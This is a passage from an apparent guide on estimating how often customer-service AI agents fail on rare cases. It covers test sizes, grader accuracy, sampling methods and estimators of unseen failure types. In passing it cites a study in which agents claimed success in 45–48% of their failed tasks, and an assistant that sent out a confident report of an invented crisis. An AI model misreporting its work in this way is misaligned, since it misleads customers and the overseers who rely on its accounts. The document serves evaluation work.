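The shop gets 50,000 requests a month, so handing over 30% means 15,000 cases. At five minutes each, that is 1,250 hours of work, enough for about eight full-time staff.

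*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on customers in a field experiment at Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, in August 2024. The agent handled 11,069 chats about standard problems, and a person took over in 65% of them. The table compares these chats with similar ones that a person handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) |
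|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| No handover | 35.0% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |

Handing staff a problem that the agent couldn't solve took extra time but didn't lower ratings. Once customers were frustrated, a handover helped much less, and staff put less effort into those chats. Wang and colleagues conclude that early handover matters. That's plausible, but some of those customers might have become frustrated with a person too, and the researchers couldn't account for that when matching chats. The agent is also more than two years old, so a current one would probably need fewer handovers.

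An agent can sometimes ask a member of staff a short question instead of handing over the whole case. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents and staff work together, describes a customer with two open orders who mentions cancelling one. The agent asks a member of staff which one to cancel, offers a few options, and follows a default if nobody replies in time. For a refund, the default should be to wait. The proposal also recommends tracking how often an agent abstains, because a high rate may mean that a tool is missing or a policy is unclear, which the company can fix.

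### When nobody notices

Thresholds and handovers can't help when neither the agent nor the software around it detects a failure. The best record of such failures is Wu's study of the personal assistant mentioned earlier, which runs scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages and digests. The 22 incidents in the study went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. People discovered about 70% of the failures by noticing something odd in the assistant's output, while most of the system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks kept passing.

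In four incidents, the system turned faulty or unlabelled information into a believable message. In one, error messages ended up in a file meant to contain news for a language model. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis that had never happened at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest. A similar failure in the shop would be an agent receiving an error page from the payment system and writing the customer a friendly note about her refund.

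In the 60-day failure, a backup didn't work because the operating system had blocked access to a disk. The diagnostic tools lacked permission too, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal. An agent can make the same mistake if its search for a customer's earlier refunds fails and returns an empty list, and it concludes that there weren't any.

Evidence from one system can show that failures like these happen, how they happen, and that thousands of passing tests don't rule them out, but not how common they are elsewhere. Many of the 22 incidents came from faulty setup or deployment and had little to do with unusual requests. Wu included only failures that had escaped the automated checks, so the poor record of those checks is partly a result of the selection. The owner also read the output unusually closely, whereas a shop's staff may never see most of what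 its agent writes. The study leaves out failures that were still undiscovered when it ended, so some may well have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days.

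## How large must a test be to observe a rare failure?

A test needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including a failure that happens once in 1,000 requests, and about 30,000 for one that happens once in 10,000. These figures apply when the requests are a random sample of production traffic, their outcomes are independent, and somebody notices every failure. Few pilots meet all three conditions, so most have to be larger.

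### The chance of seeing one type of failure

Suppose a failure type occurs with probability p on each request. The chance that it doesn't occur on a given request is 1 − p, so the chance that it occurs on none of n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of seeing it, (1 − p)^n has to equal 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

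| How often the failure occurs | Chance that a 500-request pilot includes it | Requests for a 50% chance | Requests for a 95% chance | Requests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The same equation shows which failure rates a clean test rules out. If the shop tests n requests and none fails, it can reject any failure rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the highest rate it can't reject is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After a pilot of 500 requests with no failures, the real failure rate could still be 0.6%, or 300 failures a month in production. The same arithmetic gives the 275 million miles that self-driving cars would have to drive without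 a death to show that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'.

A 95% limit can still be wrong. In one test in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a program that scheduled its steps at random had a known 1-in-70 chance of success, yet it failed all 256 times. The chance of that was 2.5%. Someone who didn't know the true probability would have used the rule of three and put the upper limit on the success rate at 1.2%, below the real rate of 1.4%.

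A clean result also means little if the rare condition never came up during the test. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) examines how models respond when a tool occasionally fails. In a first analysis, the tool never failed at the three lowest failure rates, so the models had nothing to respond to. The shop should likewise count the split refunds in its pilot before concluding that the agent can handle them.

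Every failure in the test raises the number of requests needed. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the shop needs 2,995 requests if none fails, about 4,700 if one fails and about 6,300 if two do. These figures come from the exact Clopper–Pearson limit, which works for any number of failures. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this limit to decide whether to accept an agent whose supplier won't reveal how it works. With a looser standard, such as a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, 45 runs without a failure are enough.

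### Many types of failure

A failure that happens once in 10,000 requests occurs only five times a month at the shop. But if the agent has 200 such failure types, each with a different cause, together they make 2% of requests fail, or 1,000 a month.

A pilot of 500 requests would include about ten failures, almost certainly of about ten different types. If the shop fixes all of them, 190 types remain and the failure rate falls from 2% to 1.9%. Another 500 requests would include nine or ten failures, nearly all of new types.

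| Requests tested | Types seen, out of 200 | Failure rate after fixing them |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 1.90% |
| 5,000 | 79 | 1.21% |
| 10,000 | 126 | 0.74% |
| 30,000 | 190 | 0.10% |
| 50,000 | 199 | 0.01% |

It takes about 30,000 requests to see 95% of the types, and about 83,000 for a 95% chance of seeing every type. At two minutes each, checking 30,000 requests would take 1,000 hours.

The pilot of 500 is still useful for measuring the overall failure rate. Ten failures in 500 put that rate between about 1% and nearly 4%. But as in Koopman's car example, the rate alone doesn't show whether the failures have a few causes or many. Estimating how many types of failure are still unseen takes different methods.

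### Requests that aren't independent

Ten requests from one customer usually tell the shop less than ten requests from ten customers. If the agent copes with her accent once, it will probably cope the next time too. The effective sample size is the number of independent requests that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of requests per customer, and ρ is the share of variation in outcomes due to differences between customers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same correction to several texts written by one person.

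Suppose the shop's 500 requests come from 50 customers who each make ten. If ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is 500 ÷ 1.9, or 263, and a pilot with no failures rules out only failure rates above 1.1%, instead of 0.6%. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 91 and the limit is 3.3%. These limits are approximate because the formula was designed for averages, not rare events.

Repeated test runs can lose even more information. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculated an effective sample size of 257 for 1,280 runs of 84 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and only 30 for 520 runs of 13 command-line tasks. A company that runs 13 tasks 40 times each learns a lot about those tasks but very little about others.

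The shop can't estimate ρ from a pilot with no failures, because the outcomes don't vary. It can use a value from an earlier test, or avoid needing one by sampling only one request per customer.

Requests made on the same day can also fail together. If the payment system goes down on one day in 50 and the agent fails on every request that day, its long-run failure rate is 2%. But a five-day pilot has a 90% chance of missing the problem, even if it covers thousands of requests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic" for this sort of reason. Spreading the same 500 requests over several months would help more than adding requests to a five-day pilot.

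### Failures that graders miss

If graders catch only a share s of failures, the chance of observing a failure with probability p per request at least once in n requests drops to 1 − (1 − s × p)^n. The test then has to be about 1/s times as large to give the same chance of observing the failure. To have a 95% chance of observing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests, a test needs about 3,300 requests if graders catch 90% of failures, 6,000 if they catch half, and 15,000 if they catch a fifth.

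Automated checks can miss most of the failures in a test. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had people review test conversations with a food-ordering agent that was already in use. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the system's automated check had caught two. In another, they found 23 defects, and the check had caught none. The model that graded the conversations had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the pass-or-fail result depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not on those notes, so testing more conversations would not have fixed the problem.

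Judges also miss failures when they go by appearances. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two judge models marked between 9% and 38% of failed phone tasks as successful, depending on the judging method and the agent. Sometimes the final screen only resembled the right one, or the agent had ignored a condition such as "cheapest". An agent's own account can't replace a judge, since *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures in some customer-service tests.

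A high detection rate can be misleading. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the errors of four types. But those errors didn't change the reply, so the model saw the same text as in the correct runs, which it flagged just as often. When the same model had to check each step, it caught all of these errors and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs.

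People miss failures too, and 74% of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed rely mainly on human evaluation. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants were confident in their checks but missed silent defects because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence of particular errors.

If the shop knows how well its graders do, it can correct the measured failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which amounts to

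true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If graders flag 2.5% of requests, catch 80% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of successes, the true failure rate is (2.5 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or about 1.9%. When failures are rare, this correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the same graders would flag about 1.08% of requests. Estimating the false alarm rate at 0.9% instead of 1% would then give a failure rate of 0.23%, more than double the real one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction is useless when a check flags nothing.

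The shop can measure the detection rate by planting known failures among the records it sends to graders. It should include some that look like successes, since graders are most likely to miss those.

### Staff corrections and changes during the test

Many companies begin by having a person approve or correct each action. This protects customers but also hides failures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents did better with human help than alone.

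Say the shop's agent would fail on 2% of requests, but staff correct 80% of those failures before they take effect. The pilot then shows a failure rate of 0.4%, or two failures in 500 requests instead of ten. If the shop removes the staff because of that result, failures rise fivefold. To measure the agent's own failure rate, the shop should save each action the agent proposes before anyone edits it, and count every necessary correction as a failure. Even then, the pilot won't show what the agent would have done after an uncorrected mistake.

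The model can also change while the test is running. Suppose the shop plans 3,000 requests to establish a limit of 0.1%, and its provider replaces the model after 2,000. Even if all 3,000 go well, the new model has handled only 1,000 of them, so its limit is 0.3%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) concludes that failure probabilities must be estimated again from new runs after a model update.

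The shop might not know that the model has changed, because some model names are aliases that providers redirect to newer versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that five of nine providers document a way to keep the version fixed, but none publishes enough for an outsider to verify which version is running. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which could have been random variation. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that was measured in GPT-4o in May 2026 but was absent from all eight repeat runs in June. The researchers used a dated version name both times and attribute the difference to a silent update, though they couldn't inspect the model. The shop should use a dated version where it can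 and regularly rerun a fixed set of requests to detect changes.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that after fixing a failure, it's more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to ignore the earlier results and start counting again. In their example, a company wants a 99% chance that the next 46 requests will all succeed. If it initially considers every failure rate equally likely, it needs 4,602 requests without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails. Assuming that the fix changed nothing is reasonable because a fix can miss the real cause or introduce a new fault.

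### Testing rare groups more heavily

Stratified testing can reduce the number of requests a company needs to test if it already knows which rare groups are risky. The company tests more requests from those groups than a random sample would contain, then weights each group's results by its share of traffic.

For example, wholesale orders might make up 5% of the shop's requests. A random pilot of 500 would include about 25 of them. Here the shop tests 100 instead:

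| Group | Share of traffic | Requests tested | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale | 5% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 1.0% |
| Everything else | 95% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The overall failure rate is about 1.5%, not the 4.4% that comes from dividing 22 failures by 500 requests. If the rates in the table are right, this estimate is about as precise as one from 950 random requests.

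The saving is larger when the aim is to find a particular failure. A failure that affects 1 in 50 wholesale requests affects 1 in 1,000 requests overall. The shop needs to test 149 wholesale requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it, or 2,995 requests chosen at random.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for risky groups. The study tested three small models on maths problems made from templates with changeable names and numbers. A program noted which values appeared in failed problems, sampled those values more often, and repeated the process. To correct for this oversampling, it weighted each failure by the problem's probability in the original mix divided by its probability in the new one. On one template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, and the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for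 an equally precise estimate, but in another comparison it needed only 3.7 times fewer.

Customers' requests don't come from templates, so a shop shouldn't expect 156-fold savings. The program also needs to find some failures before it can learn where to look for more. Kim and colleagues left out model-template combinations that produced too few failures.

Oversampling works badly if the shop is wrong about where the risks are. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates can become unstable when the new sample nearly excludes some failures. If a kind of request makes up 1% of traffic but only 0.01% of the test, each such failure counts as much as 100 ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues limit this problem by mixing in some of the original distribution. If the shop draws half its test at random from all traffic, no request can count as more than two.

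### How the cost of errors changes the size

Less harmful errors need less testing because a company can tolerate more of them. If a shop accepts one poor product suggestion in 100, it needs 299 test requests with no poor suggestions to show at 95% confidence that the agent meets that standard. If it accepts one refund in 10,000 going to the wrong account, it needs 29,956 test refunds with no such error. The shop could also have a person approve large refunds, and would then need less evidence before letting the agent handle small ones alone.

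Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures "a great start". That is reasonable advice for early development, when a change to the agent often makes a difference large enough for a small test to detect. But passing so few tasks doesn't establish a low failure rate. Even if the agent handled 50 randomly chosen requests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 5.8%, and tasks chosen from past failures aren't a random sample.

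Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a minimum sample size from how serious a missed failure would be. Red-team evaluations are designed to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, but the method also applies to ordinary failures.

1. Choose two failure rates to tell apart, an unacceptable rate p and an acceptable one. Kaur's main examples use p/2 for the acceptable rate.
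2. Estimate L, the cost of launching an unacceptable agent divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one.
3. Estimate the odds, before the test, that the agent is unacceptable. Even odds count as 1.
4. Run enough requests that a clean result would lower those odds to 1/L. From even odds, this takes about n = 2 × ln(L) ÷ p.

| Cost of a bad launch compared with a needless delay | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
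|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 1,000 times | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |

The required test size depends much more on how rare the failure is than on its cost. A failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many requests, while raising the cost ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the number by only 50%. A shop can therefore use a rough estimate of cost, as long as it thinks carefully about the failure rate.

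The minimum test size also depends on the acceptable rate. At p = 1 in 100 and a cost ratio of 100, lowering the acceptable rate from half of p to a tenth of p reduces the minimum from 915 to 509, because the two rates are easier to tell apart.

This calculation has no separate term for the detection rate. Kaur defines p as the rate "under the scoring rule in use", so it covers only the failures that graders record. If graders catch half of all failures, the team running the test has to halve both rates, and the minimum in the same example rises from 915 to 1,836. A team that enters the true failure rate without this adjustment will run too small a test.

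Kaur's more general version replaces the two failure rates with the probabilities that a test provokes and records a failure in an unacceptable agent and in an acceptable one. The probability for the acceptable agent has to include false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a skilled tester gets a harmful result from 90% of unacceptable agents and 10% of acceptable ones. One attempt by that tester that produces no harmful result is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a test that provokes harm once in 1,000 prompts. But a tester who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has made only one attempt.

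## How can failures that no test has shown be estimated?

A company can estimate how often its agent will fail in new ways by counting the types of failure that occurred exactly once in a pilot, but the same counts don't give a reliable estimate of how many new types there are.

Statisticians call this the species problem. In the early 1940s, a naturalist named Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) gives an estimate of 75, using a formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956.

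For the imaginary shop, each failure type corresponds to a species, and a type that occurs exactly once in a sample is a singleton. Singletons matter because they could easily have been absent from the pilot. If eight types occurred once each, there are probably others about as rare that did not occur at all. A type that occurred 40 times was never likely to be absent, so the shop can learn little from it about rarer types.

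### Missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a type not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, is

missing mass ≈ number of singletons ÷ n

where n is the number of requests in the sample. To see why, take one request out of the pilot and check whether its failure type occurs anywhere in the rest. If it was a singleton, it doesn't, so that request would have been a surprise. Doing this for every request in turn gives the share that would have been surprises. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, note that the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample one request smaller.

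Suppose the shop's pilot of 500 requests has ten failures of nine types, eight seen once and one seen twice. The missing mass is 8 ÷ 500, or 1.6%. If the shop fixes all nine types, it should still expect about 800 failures a month in production.

Another pilot might also have ten failures, six from misreading the status "processing" and four from separate causes. Its failure rate would also be 2%, but its estimated missing mass would be only 0.8%. The number of singletons can therefore help distinguish Koopman's two cases, a few common faults and a great many rare ones, when the failure rate alone can't.

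The method also works for kinds of request. In the Zipf example, about 147 of the 500 requests would be the only ones of their kind. From that count, the shop could estimate that about 29% of production traffic consists of kinds its pilot missed, without knowing how many kinds exist.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only eight singletons, a count consistent with a missing mass from about 0.7% to 3.2%. If the pilot has no failures, the formula gives zero, and the rule of three is a safer guide. Better formulas offer a modest gain. Lee and Böhme used a search program to find estimators for particular samples, and these estimators had a mean squared error about 80% of Good–Turing's.

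### The number of types

The usual estimate of the number of types is Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao. Let f₁ be the number of types seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In its bias-corrected form,

number of types ≥ types seen + f₁ × (f₁ − 1) ÷ (2 × (f₂ + 1))

For the shop, that gives at least 9 + (8 × 7) ÷ (2 × 2) = 23 types. The classic version, which uses f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) as the second term, gives 41.

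Chao1 estimates only a minimum. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), a paper that applies it to music, points out that there could always be more types. If the shop's agent had another 10,000 failure types that each occurred once in a billion requests, the pilot's results would look practically the same. Together, these types would cause about one failure every two months, so missing them would matter only if the failures were very damaging.

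Good and Toulmin's formula instead predicts how many new types will appear in a further sample. If that sample is t times as large as the first one,

new types ≈ t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

For Corbet's next two years, t is 1 and the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − …, which comes to 75. For the shop's next 500 requests, the sum is 8 − 1, or 7.

To check these estimates, suppose the agent really has the 200 failure types from the earlier example, each occurring once in 10,000 requests. The third column of the table shows what the shop would have estimated if all ten failures had been of different types.

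| Quantity | Estimate with one repeated type | Estimate with ten different types | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Number of failure types | at least 23 | at least 55 | 200 |
| New types in the next 500 requests | 7 | 10 | about 9 |
| New types in the next 5,000 requests | −20 | 100 | about 75 |

The estimate of the missing mass is close either way. The estimated number of types is far too low, and a single repeat cuts it from 55 to 23. Chao1 depends heavily on the number of types seen twice, which averages only 0.24 in a pilot like this. Putting the average counts into the classic formula would give almost exactly 200, but a real pilot contains a whole number of repeated types, usually zero and sometimes one.

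The last row shows why Good and Toulmin's formula is reliable only up to about a doubling of the sample. Beyond that, the powers of t grow so fast that one repeated type can make the prediction negative. Orlitsky and colleagues reduce the weight of the later terms, which extends the range to a multiple of the sample size that grows with the logarithm of n. They also prove that no method can do substantially better for every possible distribution. One of their versions predicts about 28 new types in the next 5,000 requests, which is possible but much too low. The logarithm of 500 is about 6 and that of 50,000 is about 11, so even a pilot a hundred times larger wouldn't increase the multiple much. A month of production is 100 times the size of the shop's pilot, which is well beyond the range of this method.

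### Use in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these tools to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software millions of generated inputs to look for crashes. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its species is the path it takes through the code, together with whether it causes a crash. Böhme's main example is a week-long run on the image library libjpeg-turbo.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
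|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

New paths had become about nine times rarer, although someone who looked only at the last row would think that discoveries were speeding up. The run never produced a crash. An input that caused one would count as a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

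The estimated number of paths was less steady. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths, and the 24-hour figures about 5,200. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low.

The fuzzer also built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new code, so it wasn't sampling at random. Ten minutes into the run, an extrapolation predicted that the share of code tested would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work by Böhme and others showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk in this kind of fuzzing. A shop has the same problem if its testers look for more failures like the ones they have just found, and avoids it if it samples its traffic at random.

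### Use on language models and agents

Researchers have since used these estimates to study what language models know and how varied their answers are. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked nine models to name mathematical theorems, merged different names for the same theorem, and estimated how many more each model could have named. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). The estimated totals would be a weak basis for ranking models, though, because the researchers extrapolated to 100 times the number of answers they had collected.

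*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives a smaller example, with 15 answers from a model to one question. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once, so the estimated missing mass was 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. As in the shop's pilot, this was close to the true value, which the researchers had set at 21%, but Chao1 greatly underestimated the number of unseen meanings, giving about two when there were 21.

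No published study appears to have applied Good–Turing or Chao1 to an agent's failure types. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) describes the missing measurement, which involves repeatedly drawing samples of failures from a single deployment and plotting how the number of types grows with the sample. Published lists of failure types usually give only the final number of types.

The closest work on agents is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which uses capture–recapture to estimate the number of missing actions instead of failure types. The method estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete records. If one log has 80 actions, another has 60, and 48 appear in both, the first log recorded 80% of the second log's actions. If it also recorded 80% of all actions, there were 100 in total.

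In Theodoro's live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In simulations, the method could fail with no sign in its output. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that another record also couldn't show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. A shop could use the same method on two reviewers' lists of failures, but if both reviewers tend to miss silent failures, the estimate will be too low.

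### When are two failures one type?

All of these counts depend on how the shop groups its failures, and finer labels produce a longer tail, as they do with intents. If two of the eight singletons have the same cause, the missing-mass estimate falls from 1.6% to 1.2% and the Chao1 estimate falls from 23 types to 13.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the estimate can depend on how failures are grouped. The researchers grouped 961 agent failures by cause, using a language model and a measure of how similar the explanations were. Depending on the settings, they got anywhere from 23 to 665 groups. At a middle setting there were 505 groups, 381 of which contained only one failure, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure is of a new type would be 40%. At the strictest setting, it would be 65%. Neither figure is a sound forecast, because the researchers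 pooled different agents and built many of the tests around failures they had already found.

One fix should remove every failure of the same type, so the most direct way to check whether failures share a type is to fix one and rerun the others. Before it has a fix, the shop can test whether its explanation of a failure holds on other tasks. Huang and colleagues built new tasks that kept the suspected cause but changed details such as the subject or file format. Of the 94 explanations they tested on at least three such tasks, 20 held on at least two-thirds of the tasks and 48 held on none. Many causes that sounded general may therefore have been specific to one task.

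*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling a run that has several errors by the first one that materially reduced its chance of success. The book-length guide acknowledges that little evidence supports this procedure, but a fixed rule at least keeps the labels consistent. The shop could also group its failures into broad categories, then into narrow ones, and report the estimate from each grouping.

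### Forecasting from the worst requests

Good–Turing treats each request as a success or a failure. But an agent may fail on the same request in only one run out of a hundred, and a single run will usually not show it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small failure probabilities to forecast failures in much larger samples.

1. Take a sample of requests and estimate the probability p that the model fails on each one, for example by running it many times.
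2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the rarer requests expected in a larger sample, and convert the scores back to probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 requests. The worst fails 1% of the time, and the tenth worst fails 0.1% of the time. The tenth worst of 1,000 is roughly what one would expect the worst of 100 to be. If we use only these two points for simplicity, each tenfold increase in requests divides −ln p by 1.5, where p is the failure rate of the worst request.

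| Number of requests | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models from 2024, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for samples of 10,000 to 90,000. In their tests of misuse, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

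With an error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean a true failure rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and some errors were much larger. The forecast also depends on only ten queries, so a different sample can change it considerably. It is probably more useful for deciding which kinds of request to test further than for promising a particular failure rate.

The method also requires many agent runs. Testing 1,000 requests 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and a request that fails 0.1% of the time would still have a 90% chance of showing no failure in its 100 runs. Jones and colleagues avoided most of this repeated sampling by calculating the probability of a specific output directly from the model. That is much harder for an agent, which can fail in many ways over many steps.

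### Importance sampling

The previous section described importance sampling, which reduces the number of runs needed by oversampling risky inputs and then reweighting the results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the input the same and sample replies from an altered model that produces the unwanted behaviour more often, then correct for the change with the same kind of weighting.

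Suppose 5 of 500 replies from the altered model are failures, and each of those 5 was 100 times less likely under the original model. Each counts as a hundredth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would probably contain no failures.

In tests on small open models, sampling from an altered model matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The altered model must be able to produce the same failures as the original, and the tester needs the probability of each reply under both models. A company that uses a provider's hosted model often can't get those probabilities.

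Each estimate also applies to only one input. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for "cancel my subscription" may therefore be badly wrong for "end my plan". Much like Jones and colleagues, Angell and colleagues combined estimates from many queries using extreme value theory to forecast the risk on new ones.

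### What if the requests change?

Forecasts of production failures from a pilot assume that production requests will come from the same distribution as the pilot requests. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that data from a trial with real users can make the test more realistic but can't account for changes over time.

Suppose the shop fixes all nine failure types and expects a failure rate of 1.6%. It then launches the loyalty credit, which accounts for 5% of requests, and the agent fails on a fifth of those. The failure rate rises to about 2.5%. A new model or a changed payment system could also raise it.

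The shop could check for such changes by using the first 250 requests of the pilot to predict how many new failure types will appear in the next 250, then comparing the prediction with the result. A large gap could mean that the requests or the agent changed, but with so few failures it could also be due to chance.

Another check is to freeze the list of failure types and see how well it covers later failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* froze its own list before classifying 69 failures from 12 newer studies. The shop could freeze its list at the end of the pilot, then measure each month what share of all requests fail in a way not on the list. If that share is well above the 1.6% it estimated, the pilot no longer represents production and the shop needs a new sample.

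## Can test cases written by AI models stand in for real rare cases?

Test cases written by AI models, called synthetic test cases, can reveal failures that a pilot missed, but they are poor evidence of how often an agent will fail in production. They are quick and safe to use. Alcobaça and colleagues report that Nubank can run 100 simulated conversations with its card agent in under ten minutes on average, and no customer suffers if the agent gets one wrong.

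### How do people make synthetic test cases?

The simplest way to generate test cases is to describe the agent to a language model and ask for edge cases. For the imaginary shop, a model might suggest a return on the last permitted day or a refund to an expired card. The shop could also give the model a real request to vary, such as changing a return of one lamp to a return of three lamps from two orders. It can vary the customers too by adding personas, short descriptions such as "a retired teacher who writes in short sentences and loses patience quickly".

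These methods produce only an opening message, but many failures happen later in a conversation. To test for those, developers have a second model play the customer. In τ-bench, this simulated user receives a goal and chats with the agent. Software then checks whether the shop's final records are correct. In τ²-bench, the simulated user can also call tools. Nubank's simulator, Snowglobe, also makes up the results of the agent's tool calls, so the agent can "reissue" a card without touching a real account.

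Each test case also needs a correct expected result. If a model writes both the request and the expected result, and misreads the returns policy, an agent that follows the policy will fail the test.

### Finding failures, covering them and estimating their rate

A company might want generated cases for three different reasons, and they need different things from the cases.

| Aim | What the generated cases need | What happens if a kind of case is missing |
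|---|---|---|
| Find some failures | Situations that could really happen, with a known right answer | The test can still find other failures |
| Cover the kinds of failure | Every important kind, at least a few times | The company doesn't learn about that kind |
| Estimate the failure rate | Every kind in its real proportion, and customers who behave realistically throughout | The estimate is wrong by an unknown amount |

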